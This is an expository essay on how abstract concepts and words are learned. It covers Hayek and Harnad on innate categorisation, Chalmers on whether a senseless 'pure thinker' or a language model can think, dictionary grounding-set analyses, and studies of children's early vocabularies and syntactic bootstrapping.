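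Hayek also explains why words might appear in the opposite order. He suggests that people developed words mainly to call up images of absent things, and that nobody can form an image of a rule that guides their own behaviour. People may therefore be able to notice and name such a rule only at an advanced stage, even if it guided them from the beginning. Hayek is writing about how languages developed, but the same could be true of a child who follows rules of grammar for years before she can state one. This is a reasonable warning against inferring the order of thought from the order of vocabulary. It also means that records of children's first words can't be evidence for or against his view.

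One objection is that Hayek counts too much as abstraction. A thermostat turns on the heating at any temperature below a set point, so it also responds to a class of events with a kind of action. Harnad uses the thermostat to distinguish following a rule from behaving in accordance with one, and Hayek's unconscious rules could all be cases of behaving in accordance with a rule. Some animals may respond to many shapes alike because they can't tell them apart, which is different from noticing the differences and ignoring them. Hayek has shown that behaviour can be general from the start, but a lion whose muscles adjust to soft ground may still have no concept of softness.

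Another objection draws on Harnad, who doubts that evolution could have anticipated most of the categories people need. Nobody inherits a disposition for telling one model of car from another, for example. Hayek can reply that experience selects among dispositions during a lifetime as well as over generations, but then learning would explain much of people's ability to categorize.

Harnad and Hayek agree that recognising anything already involves abstraction, but they differ about what experience contributes. For Harnad, the castaway on the island learns which features matter by falling ill or eating well. Hayek would say that the castaway can learn nothing from one bad mushroom unless already inclined to treat certain other mushrooms as the same kind, perhaps those of the same colour or smell.

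He seems to be right about this. The castaway may have learned the inclination from earlier lessons, but learning from those lessons also required an inclination, and the first lesson must have relied on one that the castaway had not learned. So a person must have some tendency to group things together that they did not learn from experience, just as they must learn some words without relying on other words.

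### Chalmers on a thinker without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues against the thesis that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. His term "pure thinker" refers to a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. He defines sensing broadly to include the bodily senses and anything that involves input from the outside world, sensory experience or picture-like representation.

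The idea has an eleventh-century precedent. The Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm his own existence. Chalmers notes that this man is not quite a pure thinker, because he has working senses but isn't using them.

Chalmers's own argument has three steps:

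1. We can coherently imagine a pure thinker, such as an AI system without inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.
2. Whatever we can coherently imagine is possible, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. No such reason holds up, so a pure thinker is possible.

The third step needs the most argument. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that every concept consists partly of sensory representations. Chalmers finds this plausible for "red" but not for "two", and adds that even if it were true of people, it might not be true of every possible thinker. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that having the concept of water requires some connection to actual water, but this does not seem to extend to "two". Chalmers also sees good reasons to believe that some thinking depends on the body or on action,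 but not that all of it does. He admits that his arguments are far from conclusive.

He also admits that a pure thinker could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", or actions such as walking and dancing. It might understand space only as mathematics. It could describe water or Barack Obama in general terms, but arguably could not have the ordinary concept of either. It could still have concepts of number, logic, itself, thinking, cause, law, chance and truth, and could wonder whether something outside it was causing its thoughts.

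Such a thinker could think about chance but not fully about red, which reverses the order in which children learn words. "Justice" is not among Chalmers's examples and is hard to place. A pure thinker might understand the parts that concern rules and other minds, but justice is also about harm, and this thinker would have only a partial idea of pain.

The argument is about what is possible and leaves open how anyone learns. Chalmers thinks that a human born without any senses, including the bodily ones, would very probably never develop the ability to think. His imaginary AI system has its concepts from the start, so it doesn't show how a learner could acquire them. Harnad would reject the argument's first step. He holds that a computer working through "2 + 2 = 4" only rearranges shapes, and that the sum has meaning in the heads of people who read it. Chalmers thinks that concepts such as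 "two" and "and" get their content largely from the part they play in reasoning. He and Harnad therefore disagree about whether the right pattern of reasoning can be enough for meaning, and observing children cannot settle that disagreement.

Unlike pure thinkers, language models receive and produce text. Chalmers therefore imagines a pure thinker that can also use language, and argues that it could acquire "Obama" and "water" much as people learn about strangers from newspapers. The name "Obama" would reach it through a chain of speakers leading back to Obama. The thinker would still understand "red" only partially, like the scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Harnad could answer that newspaper readers already know from experience what a person is.

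Chalmers concludes that language models' lack of senses is no good reason to deny that they think, though he does not conclude that they do. If they do think, he says, they may not fully grasp sensory concepts. Under his broad definition, text input counts as a sense. He notes that versions of GPT-4 with and without image training got similar scores on standardised tests, but also that text-only models learn from a great deal of writing about what people see and hear, which he calls an indirect sort of sensory grounding.

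### Three places where experience may lie

According to *Hayek's Post-Positivist Empiricism* (2011), whether Hayek counts as an empiricist depends on what "experience" means. The same ambiguity affects the whole dispute, because the experience behind an abstraction may be the learner's own, its ancestors', or that of the people who wrote the text it learns from.

| Learner | Own sensory experience | Ancestors' experience | Writers' experience |
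|---|---|---|---|
| A bird responding to a kind of shape it has never met | no | yes | no |
| A ten-year-old learning "justice" at school | yes | yes | yes |
| A text-only model | no, unless text counts | no | yes |
| Chalmers's pure thinker | no | no | no |

"Before experience" can mean before an individual's own experience or before that of its species. The bird responds before it has seen anything of that kind, but its response depends on encounters that shaped its species. Locke's account and most of Harnad's concern the individual's experience, whereas Hayek relies heavily on the species' experience. A newborn that sorted things into kinds would therefore be a serious problem for Locke, a smaller one for Harnad, who allows for some innate detectors, and roughly what Hayek expects.

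A text-only model has no biological ancestors, although its designers may build in assumptions that play a similar role. Its training text comes from people who have seen apples and suffered injustice. Chalmers and Harnad agree on this, but Chalmers thinks other people's experience may be enough for a model to refer to things in the world, while Harnad thinks it gives the model no meaning. If such a model groups "apple" with "pear", it shows that a learner can form this grouping without seeing fruit, but the grouping might still depend on someone having seen fruit.

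The pure thinker, which is imaginary, is the only case with "no" in every column. Chalmers also mentions a being, based on a 1966 paper by the philosopher Peter Unger, that comes into existence internally just like a person who has lost all their senses, but has never sensed anything itself. If this being can think, then experience is the usual way of getting a mind into the right state, but something else could in principle do the same. Denying that it can think means holding that a thought about apples depends on the thinker's history as well as on what is now in their head.

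## What dictionaries show about which words must be learned directly

Harnad's regress argument shows that nobody can learn every word from definitions, but it doesn't show how many words must be learned in some other way, or which ones. Harnad and his colleagues have looked for an answer in English dictionaries. They began with two learners' dictionaries, the Longman and the Cambridge, which are supposed to use only about 2,000 common words in their definitions. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues, 2008) reports that a significant number of the words in the definitions were not on the official lists. The team therefore developed a way to calculate, from the definitions, a list of words sufficient to define the rest.

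### The procedure on a dictionary of seven words

The researchers treat a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. They count only content words, so "not", "a" and "many" drop out. Here is an invented dictionary:

| Word | Definition | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| big | not small | small |
| small | not big | big |
| plant | something that was a seed | seed |
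| seed | something small that will be a plant | small, plant |
| tree | a big plant | big, plant |
| sapling | a small tree | small, tree |
| forest | many trees | tree |

The first step is to remove every word that doesn't help define another. This removes "sapling" and "forest" first, and then "tree", which appeared only in their definitions. Each of the other four words helps define a remaining word, so the removal stops. The remaining words are called the Kernel, and each dictionary has exactly one. Anyone who knows the Kernel can learn all the removed words from their definitions.

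The next step divides the Kernel into groups in which one can follow the arrows from any word to any other. "Big" and "small" form one group, and "plant" and "seed" form another. An arrow runs from "small" to "seed", but none runs back. The Core is the group whose definitions use no words from outside it, here "big" and "small". The remaining groups are Satellites. Someone who knew only the Core of this dictionary could learn no more words from it, because the definition of "tree" uses "plant", and "plant" and "seed" are each used to define the other.

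The last step is to find the smallest grounding set. Blondin Massé and colleagues proved that a set of known words is enough to learn the rest if and only if it includes at least one word from every loop of definitions. If a learner knows no word in some loop, she can't learn any of them from definitions, because each is defined using another word in the loop that she doesn't know. If she knows a word in every loop, the words she doesn't know contain no complete loop, so at least one of them is defined entirely by words she knows. She can learn that word, and the same reasoning then applies to those that remain. Mathematicians call a set that has a member in every loop a feedback vertex set, and the smallest possible one a minimum feedback vertex set.

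The invented dictionary has two loops of two words each, so a learner who knows one word from each loop can work out all the rest. There are four ways to choose these two words. A learner who starts with "small" and "seed" can work out "big" and "plant", then "tree", and finally "sapling" and "forest".

The last step is hard in a real dictionary because no known method finds the smallest set quickly in every network. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) used optimisation software to find the smallest set for the two learners' dictionaries. For the much larger Merriam-Webster and WordNet, they found sets close to the smallest possible after several days of computing.

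### How many words are enough

| | Cambridge | Longman | Merriam-Webster | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words analysed | 25,132 | 31,026 | 91,388 | 85,195 |
| Kernel | 2,241 | 2,326 | 10,955 | 9,802 |
| Core | 2,009 | 1,786 | 7,977 | 6,392 |
| Satellites | 232 | 540 | 2,978 | 3,410 |
| Smallest grounding set | 373 | 452 | 1,396 | 1,094 |
| Share of that set from the Core | 84% | 63% | 57% | 51% |

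The smallest sets make up 1.3 to 1.5 per cent of each dictionary and, on average, 15 per cent of the Kernel. Satellite words are overrepresented in them. In the Longman, 31 per cent of Satellite words belong to the smallest set that the researchers found, compared with 16 per cent of Core words. One would expect this if the Satellites consist of many small loops, since at least one word in each loop must already be known.

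The totals depend heavily on how researchers prepare the dictionary. In *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon*, Picard, Lord and colleagues (2013) put the Longman's smallest set at 2,254 words, five times the later figure. Their Longman Kernel was also twice as large, so part of the difference must come from the preparation.

Both studies handled words with several meanings by keeping only the first meaning listed. Blondin Massé and colleagues give the example of "dominant", which the Longman defines as "the fifth note of a musical scale of eight notes". The Longman lists 16 meanings of "scale", and the musical one is not the most common, so the network connects "dominant" to the wrong kind of scale. Such errors can create loops that no reader would get caught in. In a separate study, *Self reference in word definitions*, Levary, Eckmann and colleagues (2011) found that long loops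 usually come from misread meanings, though they argue that loops in general reflect how a language forms its concepts. The true smallest sets may therefore differ somewhat from the reported sizes, but a figure in the hundreds or low thousands seems reasonable.

### Early and common, but not especially concrete

In all four dictionaries, Core words are on average the most frequent and the earliest learned, followed by Satellite words and then by words outside the Kernel. The ages come from adults' estimates of when they learned each word. The differences are not very big, and the age differences shrink considerably once the researchers remove the effect of frequency.

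Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues suggest that people learn grounding words early because they acquire them in a fundamentally different way, through direct experience. A simpler explanation is that dictionary writers try to define words using words readers already know, as the Longman and Cambridge dictionaries do by policy. Early, common words would then end up in the Kernel however people had learned them.

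The results for concreteness are more surprising, because the grounding words should be the more concrete ones if people learn them through their senses and the rest through language. *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (Picard, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2009) describes Core words as more abstract than other words in one analysis but as more concrete in its summary. The group's 2013 paper called it "almost certain" that the Core was the most concrete part. A year later, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues reported that Core words were less concrete than Satellite words and about as concrete as words outside the Kernel.

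The later paper does not discuss this reversal, but two explanations can be ruled out. The choice of dictionary cannot explain it, because the 2013 result came from the Longman alone, and the Longman is also one of the four dictionaries that show the new pattern. Nor can the regression that the 2013 paper partly relied on to separate the effects of age, frequency and concreteness, because the Core was also more concrete than the Satellites in that paper's simple comparison of averages.

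Two other changes could explain it. Picard and colleagues used an older database with ratings for only about a quarter of the dictionary's words, while the later study used the much larger set from Brysbaert and colleagues. The Satellites in the Longman also shrank from 2,762 words to 540, although the Core stayed about the same size (1,894 and then 1,786). At least four-fifths of the words that counted as Satellites in 2013 no longer did, so the two papers compared the Core with largely different sets of words. Neither paper tried the old ratings on the new Satellites, which would have shown which change mattered more.

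The later result is probably more reliable, because it rests on more ratings and holds in four dictionaries, but it has weaknesses. Brysbaert told the researchers that nearly half the words in Merriam-Webster and WordNet are chemical or biological terms, such as names of plants and tissues, and that many have no ratings because ordinary raters don't know them. Many of these words name visible things, so the words outside the Kernel may be more concrete than their average rating suggests. The Satellites also contain more nouns and fewer verbs than the Core, which might be enough to make them look more concrete. The paper's text describes the Core words in the smallest sets as less concrete than random Core words, but a figure caption describes the sets as more concrete.

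Other work also suggests that the words at the centre of a dictionary are fairly abstract. Poulin (2019), in *Stratégies efficaces pour l'apprentissage des mots d'un dictionnaire*, cites a 2003 study by Clark, which found that words on the Longman and Cambridge defining lists were mostly more abstract than other words. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, analysed eight dictionaries and found no obvious trend in ordinary networks. They then translated the definitions into a notation that represents the meaning of a sentence and labels each sense of a word separately. In the networks built from this notation, the words that remained after reduction were learned younger and were more abstract. However, the translation discarded more definitions than the ordinary method did, so this result is suggestive at best.

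A possible reason is that definitions usually place a thing in a broader class, as "a big plant" does for "tree". Dictionary writers therefore constantly need general words, which tend to have slightly lower concreteness ratings. Words learned earlier are not always more concrete. Among the Satellites, words more definitional steps from the Core are more concrete but learned later, which Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call "a puzzle".

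### Whether any particular word is necessary

A dictionary can show that certain words cannot *all* be learned from definitions. Poulin gives an example from Merriam-Webster, which defines "own" as "to have or hold as property" and "property" as "something that is owned by a person". A learner who knows neither word cannot learn either from these definitions, so every grounding set that respects them must include at least one of the two words. But a dictionary cannot show that one particular word must be learned directly, unless that word is used to define itself, because a person who knows all the other words can learn it from its definition.

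This example doesn't fit well with the idea that people learn perceptible words through the senses and imperceptible ones through definitions. People can see that someone is holding a cup, but not that she owns it. They must learn at least one of the two words from something other than these definitions, perhaps from hearing others argue about whose cup it is. Harnad could reply that such arguments are also sensorimotor experience, since the learner sees who takes the cup and who objects. But the arguments also involve a lot of language, and the network doesn't show whether people learn the word from that language or from what they see.

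The same problem affects the larger claim that the grounding set must come from the senses. Blondin Massé and colleagues assume "some sort of grounding as given" and accept that some of it may be innate. Picard and colleagues say only that the words in the grounding set are "probably" learned through direct sensorimotor experience. The arrows would be the same if a learner had learned her first thousand words from a translator or had been born knowing them.

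In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad writes that it might be enough to learn as few as 1,000 content words directly, from among those that children learn earliest. The dictionary results fit that number but give less support to the claim about age. They show only that people learn Kernel words earlier on average, and in three of the four dictionaries more than a third of the smallest set comes from the Satellites, which people tend to learn later than the Core.

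### Knowing the defining words is not the same as learning the word

The method treats each definition as an unordered list of content words, so changing "a big plant" to "not a big plant" would make the definition of "tree" wrong without changing the network. Even a correct definition may convey too little. "Many trees" fits an orchard as well as a forest, so a person who had learned "forest" only from that definition would not know the difference. The smallest set therefore contains the fewest words someone needs to know to recognise every content word in every definition, if she looks up the rest in the right order. She might need more words, or some experience of things like forests, to understand the definitions.

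The method also requires a person to know every content word in a definition, although people often understand sentences that contain a word they don't know. It leaves out the common case of inferring a word's meaning from the way others use it. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues consider it "almost certainly false" that people learn one smallest set of words through experience and then everything else through definitions. They expect people to combine experience and definitions throughout life, with some direct experience at the start.

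Poulin's simulations give another reason not to read the results as a description of how children learn words. He compared different orders in which a learner could acquire the words of eight dictionaries, learning some directly, with effort, and the rest from definitions. Starting with the words that appear in the most definitions worked considerably better than following lists based on psychological measures such as age of acquisition. The order in which people learn words is evidently not the best preparation for using a dictionary, which is unsurprising, since toddlers need to ask for things long before they need to understand definitions.

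## Records of which words children learn first

The dictionary studies used adults' estimates of when they had learned each word. Researchers also have direct records of children's words, from checklists that parents fill in and recordings of children talking. In all three sources, concrete words come before abstract ones on average. But a few abstract words appear almost at the start, and no source covers the same children from early words like "mommy" to later ones like "justice".

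### Three kinds of record

The most widely used checklist is the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory. A parent marks which of several hundred common words the child "understands" or "understands and says". Researchers have adapted it for dozens of languages, and an open database called Wordbank collects the results. *Consistency and Variability in Children's Word Learning Across Languages* (Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues, 2019) used Wordbank data on more than 32,000 children learning ten languages. Researchers usually define a word's age of acquisition as the age at which half the children say it.

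The list reminds parents of words they might forget, and they report only what the child does now. But Bellagamba, Borghi and colleagues (2022), in *Abstractness emerges progressively over the second year of life*, warn that parents can overestimate or underestimate their children's vocabulary, partly because they give the answers they think researchers expect. Large samples even out individual errors, but not an error that most parents share. For example, Braginsky and colleagues suggest that parents everywhere may fail to notice how many function words their children understand.

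Records based on adults' memories cover far more words. In *Age-of-acquisition ratings for 30,000 English words*, Kuperman, Stadthagen-Gonzalez and Brysbaert (2012) collected estimates for 30,121 nouns, verbs and adjectives over the internet. According to NoRaRe's *Variable ENGLISH_AOA_MEAN*, 1,729 residents of the United States entered the age in years at which they thought they had learned each word. The averages correlated at 0.93 with ratings from laboratory studies, so adults agree with one another, but they could all be wrong in the same way. People who can't remember learning a word may guess from how difficult or rare it seems.

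These ratings are certainly wrong about infancy. Dobler, Stroppa and Pulvermüller point out in *What is so hard about abstract words, anyways?* (2026) that only two of the rated words, "mama" and "momma", have an average age below two. According to the checklists, the typical two-year-old already says about 300 words.

Recordings avoid both kinds of error, because researchers can hear what the child says and see what is going on. But someone has to transcribe every session, so most such studies are small. Recordings also miss any word that the child knows but doesn't happen to use while the camera is running.

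Vocabulary tests provide records for older children. Reggin, Muraki and Pexman (2021), in *Development of Abstract Word Knowledge*, used results from multiple-choice tests that cover more than 31,000 words. A word's age of acquisition is the lowest school grade in which an estimated 50 to 70 per cent of students know it. The data start at second grade, when American children are about seven. The checklists end at about two and a half or three, and of the large records described here, only adults' memories cover the years in between.

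### How much later abstract words come

Dobler and colleagues mainly simulate learning in brain-like networks, but they first estimated the delay in people. Using the concreteness ratings from Brysbaert and colleagues, they classed words in the top quarter (4.08 or above) as concrete and those in the bottom quarter (2.25 or below) as abstract. The last column below shows the delay counted from a child's first birthday instead of from birth.

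| Record | Concrete words | Abstract words | Delay | Delay counted from age one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' checklists | 20.2 months | 26.4 months | 30.5% | 76% |
| Adults' estimates | 8.6 years | 11.3 years | 32.0% | 36% |

Dobler and colleagues conclude that abstract words come about 30 per cent later than concrete ones, both in infancy and over childhood as a whole. The last column suggests that the match between these two delays means little. Children say hardly any words before their first birthday, so it would be just as reasonable to count age from then, and the two delays would then no longer be similar.

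The checklist figure has other problems. The checklist contains 325 concrete nouns, 48 concrete verbs and 9 concrete adjectives, but only 11 abstract words, such as "love", "good" and "pretend". The researchers compared these 11 with the 16 earliest-learned concrete words, keeping nouns, verbs and adjectives in the same proportions as among all the checklist's concrete words. The earliest 16 of 382 words will have a low average age of learning whatever they mean. In addition, 13 of the 16 were nouns, while all the abstract words were verbs or adjectives, which children tend to learn later than nouns even when they are concrete.

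The paper's statistical test implies a total of 25 words, so two of the 11 abstract words seem to be missing. Their absence may have had the opposite effect. If they were left out because fewer than half the children said them by 30 months, the true average for abstract words is later than 26.4 months.

The comparison based on adults' estimates is fairer, because it includes nearly 6,000 words of each kind. The ages vary widely within each group, with standard deviations of 2.7 years for concrete words and 2.3 for abstract ones. If both sets of ages roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen abstract word would have an earlier age than a randomly chosen concrete word more than a fifth of the time. So children seem to learn abstract words later on average, but knowing that a word is abstract doesn't help much in predicting when they learn it.

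### The share of abstract words at different ages

In *Acquisition of abstract concepts is influenced by emotional valence*, Ponari, Norbury and Vigliocco report that abstract words make up less than 10 per cent of children's vocabulary before the age of four and more than 40 per cent by 12. They also found that the share rises fastest at about eight and a half. Reggin and colleagues cite these figures as about 10 per cent at four and about 40 per cent by 12.

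These numbers come from adults' estimates of when they learned words, not from counts of the words children knew. Ponari and colleagues took about 13,000 words with such estimates, called a word abstract if its concreteness rating was below 3, and calculated the percentage of abstract words at each age. About 42 per cent of the words they analysed are abstract, so the share among all the words a person has learned must end up near 42 per cent by adulthood, whatever happens in childhood. The low starting share is more informative, but it relies on adults' memories of the years they remember least well.

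Two studies cited by Ponari and colleagues, one in English and one in Chinese, give some independent support for the rise in middle childhood. Parents or teachers reported which emotion words children knew, and in both studies the number rose sharply between the ages of about seven and ten. The studies covered only emotion words, so they don't show that words such as "theory" follow the same pattern.

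The psychologist Roger Brown also looked at the words people use most often, in a 1957 study. Ponari and colleagues, who take the numbers from a later review, report that 75 per cent of the most frequent words of American schoolchildren up to the eighth grade were concrete, compared with 28 per cent for adults. The psychologist Gary Lupyan and the linguist Bodo Winter likewise argued in 2018 that abstract words occur throughout ordinary language, well beyond stock examples such as "freedom". So children grow up among people who use abstract words all the time, but they learn few of them at first.

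### Abstract words among the earliest

Some abstract words appear very early. *Consistency in Early Vocabulary*, a book chapter that uses Wordbank data, lists the first ten words that children say in each of 15 languages. "Mommy" is on all 15 lists and "no" is on eight. The lists also include greetings, "thank you", "yes" and many animal noises. In several languages, children say "no" before "shoe" or "banana", even though "no" doesn't name anything a person can point to.

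Bellagamba and colleagues looked for such words in recordings of eight American children, four boys and four girls. Each child played with their mother in a laboratory playroom about every two weeks from 12 to 24 months. The toys were two telephones, a doll's bath and crib, a tea set and a wooden puzzle. The mothers did not know that the researchers were interested in abstract words. The analysis included only words the children said spontaneously, not immediate imitations.

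The children's first abstract words, at around 15 months, were "no", "yes", "I" or "me", "alldone" and "allgone". Two children also used "one" and "two" then. At around 20 months, the children began to use verbs such as "cook" and "drink" and words for inner states, such as "happy" and "want". By 22 to 24 months, they were producing more abstract words than concrete ones.

That last result depends heavily on how the researchers classified the words. They counted all action verbs and personal pronouns as highly abstract, so "drink" was abstract even when a child was holding a toy cup to a doll's mouth. "Daddy" was moderately abstract because the father was not in the room. "Bye" was concrete because it accompanies a visible event, but *Bergelson & Swingley (2013)*, a blog post about Bergelson and Swingley's study of infants, lists "bye bye" among the abstract words they tested. With such differences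 in classification, researchers will not agree on exactly when children start learning abstract words.

"No" and "allgone" would be abstract on most definitions, but a toddler may not mean by them what an adult means. One child in the study said "alldone" while handing a toy back to their mother, which requires only a sense that this game has finished. A child who says "no" to a spoonful of carrots may be refusing the carrots without any general idea of negation. S., the memory artist who could not grasp "nothing" because he could not picture it, could presumably still have said that his milk was all gone. These early words show that a child can use a word without having a thing to attach it to, but not that the child has a concept like the adult's.

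Bellagamba and colleagues also found that the children with the greatest number of abstract words at 24 months had the largest vocabularies overall, with a correlation of 0.94. They suggest that early abstract words may help children learn others, though they accept that a large vocabulary may instead make abstract words possible. The correlation may not need either explanation, because abstract words are part of the total and the two numbers would tend to rise together anyway. The study also had only eight children.

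### What infants understand before they speak

Children understand words before they can say them, so records of speech make it seem that they learn words later than they do. Experimenters can test understanding by naming one of two things in front of an infant and measuring where the infant looks. In Bergelson and Swingley's *At 6-9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns* (2012), parents named one of the pictures shown to their infants. The infants, aged six to nine months, already knew several words for foods and parts of the body.

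In *The acquisition of abstract words by young infants* (Bergelson and Swingley, 2013), 98 infants between 6 and 16 months watched two videos side by side while a parent named the event in one of them. The words included "eat" and "all gone". On average, infants looked at the correct video only from about 10 months, and they did much better from about 14 months. The four-month gap between the two studies fits the usual order, in which children learn more concrete words first. Some of the gap could come from the materials, because a six-month-old may find it harder to compare two moving scenes than two pictures of objects.

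Bergelson and Swingley suggest that infants learn abstract words later mainly because of when mothers say them, rather than because the ideas are harder. They analysed videos of mothers with their infants and found that the abstract words coincided with the events they named less often than the concrete words coincided with the objects they named. A mother may say "eat" before or after a meal, or to a child who is refusing to eat, but she tends to say "apple" when there is an apple. An infant who tries to match words with what is in view therefore gets better evidence for "apple". In a companion paper, *Social and Environmental Contributors to Infant Word Learning* (2013), they also found that infants seemed to get better at following a pointing finger at around ten months, and that pointing was correlated with the size of infants' vocabularies, both overall and for words other than nouns.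 The delay may thus reflect how well infants can work out what people are talking about, as well as which concepts they have.

### Frequency, length and usefulness

Concrete and abstract words also differ in other ways that could affect which are learned first, such as how often adults say them. In speech to young children, concrete words tend to be less frequent, although Dobler and colleagues state that concrete words are more frequent. Coffey, Zeitlin and colleagues (2024), in *It's All in the Interaction*, studied checklists for 1,461 American children between 16 and 30 months, together with transcripts of adults talking to children. They asked other adults to rate how easily each of 671 words brings an image to mind. These imageability ratings were almost identical to concreteness ratings (a correlation of 0.99), and more imageable words tended to be less frequent (a correlation of −0.52).

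| Kind of word | Average imageability (out of 7) | Average log frequency | Average share of children who say each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social words ("mommy", "hello") | 4.72 | 5.19 | 54% |
| Nouns | 6.32 | 4.64 | 46% |
| Verbs and adjectives | 4.03 | 5.65 | 37% |
| Function words | 2.03 | 7.20 | 25% |

Function words are the most frequent, but fewer children say them than any other kind of word. Nearly twice as many say nouns, even though nouns are the least frequent. So frequency doesn't explain why toddlers learn concrete words first. It might still explain why they learn "justice" later, since adults probably seldom say that word to toddlers.

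Coffey and colleagues argue that hearing a word often helps a child learn it only if the child can work out what it means. Toddlers hear "the" constantly but cannot guess its meaning from the scene. A word like "yurt" names something easy to picture, but few American toddlers hear it. The data fit this account. Children were more likely to say words that were frequent and words that were imageable (easy to picture), and words that were both had an advantage beyond the two separate effects. This added advantage was larger for younger children. Earlier studies of Norwegian and Czech found no such advantage, possibly because they left out function words and social routines.

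When Coffey and colleagues accounted for the kind of word, the effect of imageability almost disappeared for words of average frequency but remained for common words. For words one standard deviation above the average frequency, their model implies that an increase of one standard deviation in imageability multiplies the odds that a child says the word by about 1.6. Much of the apparent advantage of concrete words is therefore an advantage of nouns and social words over function words. The effects of imageability and kind of word are hard to separate because nearly all the nouns on the checklist are highly imageable. Adding abstract nouns such as "justice" and "idea" would help separate them, but hardly any toddler would say these words.

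Across ten languages, Braginsky and colleagues found that the number of sounds in a word strongly affected whether children said it but had little effect on whether they understood it. According to Dobler and colleagues, concrete words tend to be shorter, so they may have an advantage in records of speech because they are easier to pronounce. But length can't be the whole explanation, because children start saying "hot" and "bad" at noticeably different ages even though the words are equally short. Concreteness also remained one of the stronger predictors in Braginsky and colleagues' analysis after they accounted for frequency, length and several other properties, although they had to use English ratings for all ten languages.

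Usefulness is harder to measure. A one-year-old has many reasons to say "milk" and few to say "democracy". Dobler and colleagues reply that the delay continues long after children can communicate their basic needs. That is not a strong reply, since a seven-year-old still has more use for "bicycle" than for "justice". Braginsky and colleagues came closer to measuring usefulness with ratings of how strongly adults associate a word with babies. "Bottle" and "bib" score high, and "penny" and "donkey" score low. For words that children understood, this association mattered about as much overall as concreteness did, and it mattered most for the youngest children.

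The effect of concreteness, in contrast, grew with age in at least nine of the ten languages. This fits better with the early appearance of "no" and "bye" than with the idea that children can at first learn only words for things they perceive, and gradually escape that limit. Children's first words seem to be the ones that matter in their daily lives, whether or not they name anything visible, and concreteness makes more difference once children start adding words by the hundred.

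### "Dog" before "poodle" and "animal"

All these comparisons concern whether a word names something perceptible. The order is different when words are compared by how general they are. In *How Shall a Thing Be Called?* (1958), Roger Brown pointed out that children often learn "dog" before both "poodle" and "animal". So children often start with words of intermediate generality, then learn more specific and more general ones.

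Brown's explanation was that adults choose the names children hear. A dime can also be called money, a metal object or a thing, so an adult naming it for a child has to pick one. Adults tend to choose the name that groups things most usefully for the child. A toddler should treat poodles and spaniels in much the same way, for example by not pulling their tails, but should treat goldfish differently, so "dog" is a more useful name than "animal". On this account, the order in which children learn words reflects what parents find worth distinguishing, and it is weak evidence about which categories children can form. A child who has heard only "dog" might still be able to tell poodles from spaniels, or animals from furniture.

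The lists of first words fit Brown's observation, though they are limited evidence. The first ten words include one for the sound a dog makes in 11 of the 15 languages, "dog" in two, and "animal" in none. But they also include "food" in two languages. "Food" covers things as different as soup and bananas, so a very general word can come early if it is useful at mealtimes. The checklists are less helpful for studying very specific words, such as breeds of dog, because they include only a few hundred common words.

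General words may also help children learn other words. Bellagamba and colleagues describe a study by Lewis and colleagues in which children who knew more general words, such as "animal", "colour" and "move", later learned words faster than children with equally large vocabularies but fewer general words. Perhaps knowing "animal" makes it easier to learn "fox". Or perhaps these children were already better at seeing what different things have in common, which helped them learn both words.

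None of these records shows whether a child has learned a word as the name of one particular thing or of a whole class. Coffey and colleagues note that many children first use "Mommy" as a name for one person, and only later as a word for mothers in general. A child whose family has a dog could likewise first use "dog" as a name for that dog. A parent who marks "dog" on the checklist reports that the child says the word, but not whether the child would use it for an unfamiliar dog.

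## How people learn words for what they cannot see

Most children say "ball" long before they say "think". This could be because thinking is a harder idea or because watching people reveals less about what "think" means. The two explanations are hard to separate in toddlers, whose concepts and language grow at the same time. In *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning*, Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues (1998) therefore gave university students a version of the toddler's task. The students already understood what thinking is, so any difficulty must have come from the evidence available to them.

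### Guessing words from silent films

The researchers filmed four mothers at home, playing with toddlers aged 18 to 24 months, and chose the 24 nouns and 24 verbs the mothers used most. They removed the sound and inserted a beep wherever a mother had said the chosen word. Each of 84 students tried to identify eight nouns and eight verbs. The students knew whether each word was a noun or a verb and saw six uses of it. They guessed after every beep and then gave a final answer.

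The students' final answers were correct for 45 per cent of the nouns but only 15 per cent of the verbs. Every noun was identified by at least one student, but eight of the verbs, including "think", "know" and "love", were identified by nobody. A toddler who had the idea of thinking could, like these students, fail to learn the word "think" because nothing in the scene points to it.

Seeing more uses of a word helped students on average, but it also led many of them to guess words that were too general. "Look" and "play" made up more than a quarter of all the wrong final answers for verbs, and students guessed "look" more often as they saw more scenes. Nearly every scene of a mother with her toddler involves some looking. Locke thought that children form general ideas by keeping what several cases have in common, but students who did this could easily end up with a word that fitted every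 scene. The effect may be weaker in real life, where a child hears a word at scattered times and forgets many of the details between one use and the next.

Nouns seem to have an advantage because they bring an image to mind more easily. Another 60 students rated the words on this, and once Gillette and colleagues accounted for the ratings, whether a word was a noun or a verb made no detectable difference. Almost all the nouns had higher ratings than almost all the verbs, so this analysis can't separate the effect of imagery from that of word class very well. But the same pattern appeared among the verbs alone, where students identified "push" more often than "want".

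### Syntactic bootstrapping

Children do learn "think", so they must have some evidence besides the scene. According to the theory of syntactic bootstrapping, they get it partly from the structure of the sentences in which a word appears. For "think", the process might go like this:

1. A child learns some names for people and things, such as "Daddy" and "dog", by matching words with what is in view.
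2. She uses these names to work out how her language arranges sentences. If she hears "Daddy pushed the dog" while watching it happen, she has evidence that English puts the one who acts first.
3. She then hears "Daddy thinks the dog is hungry". What follows the new verb is a whole statement, "the dog is hungry", and not just the name of a thing. The verb must therefore relate Daddy to a statement, which rules out meanings like "push" and "eat".
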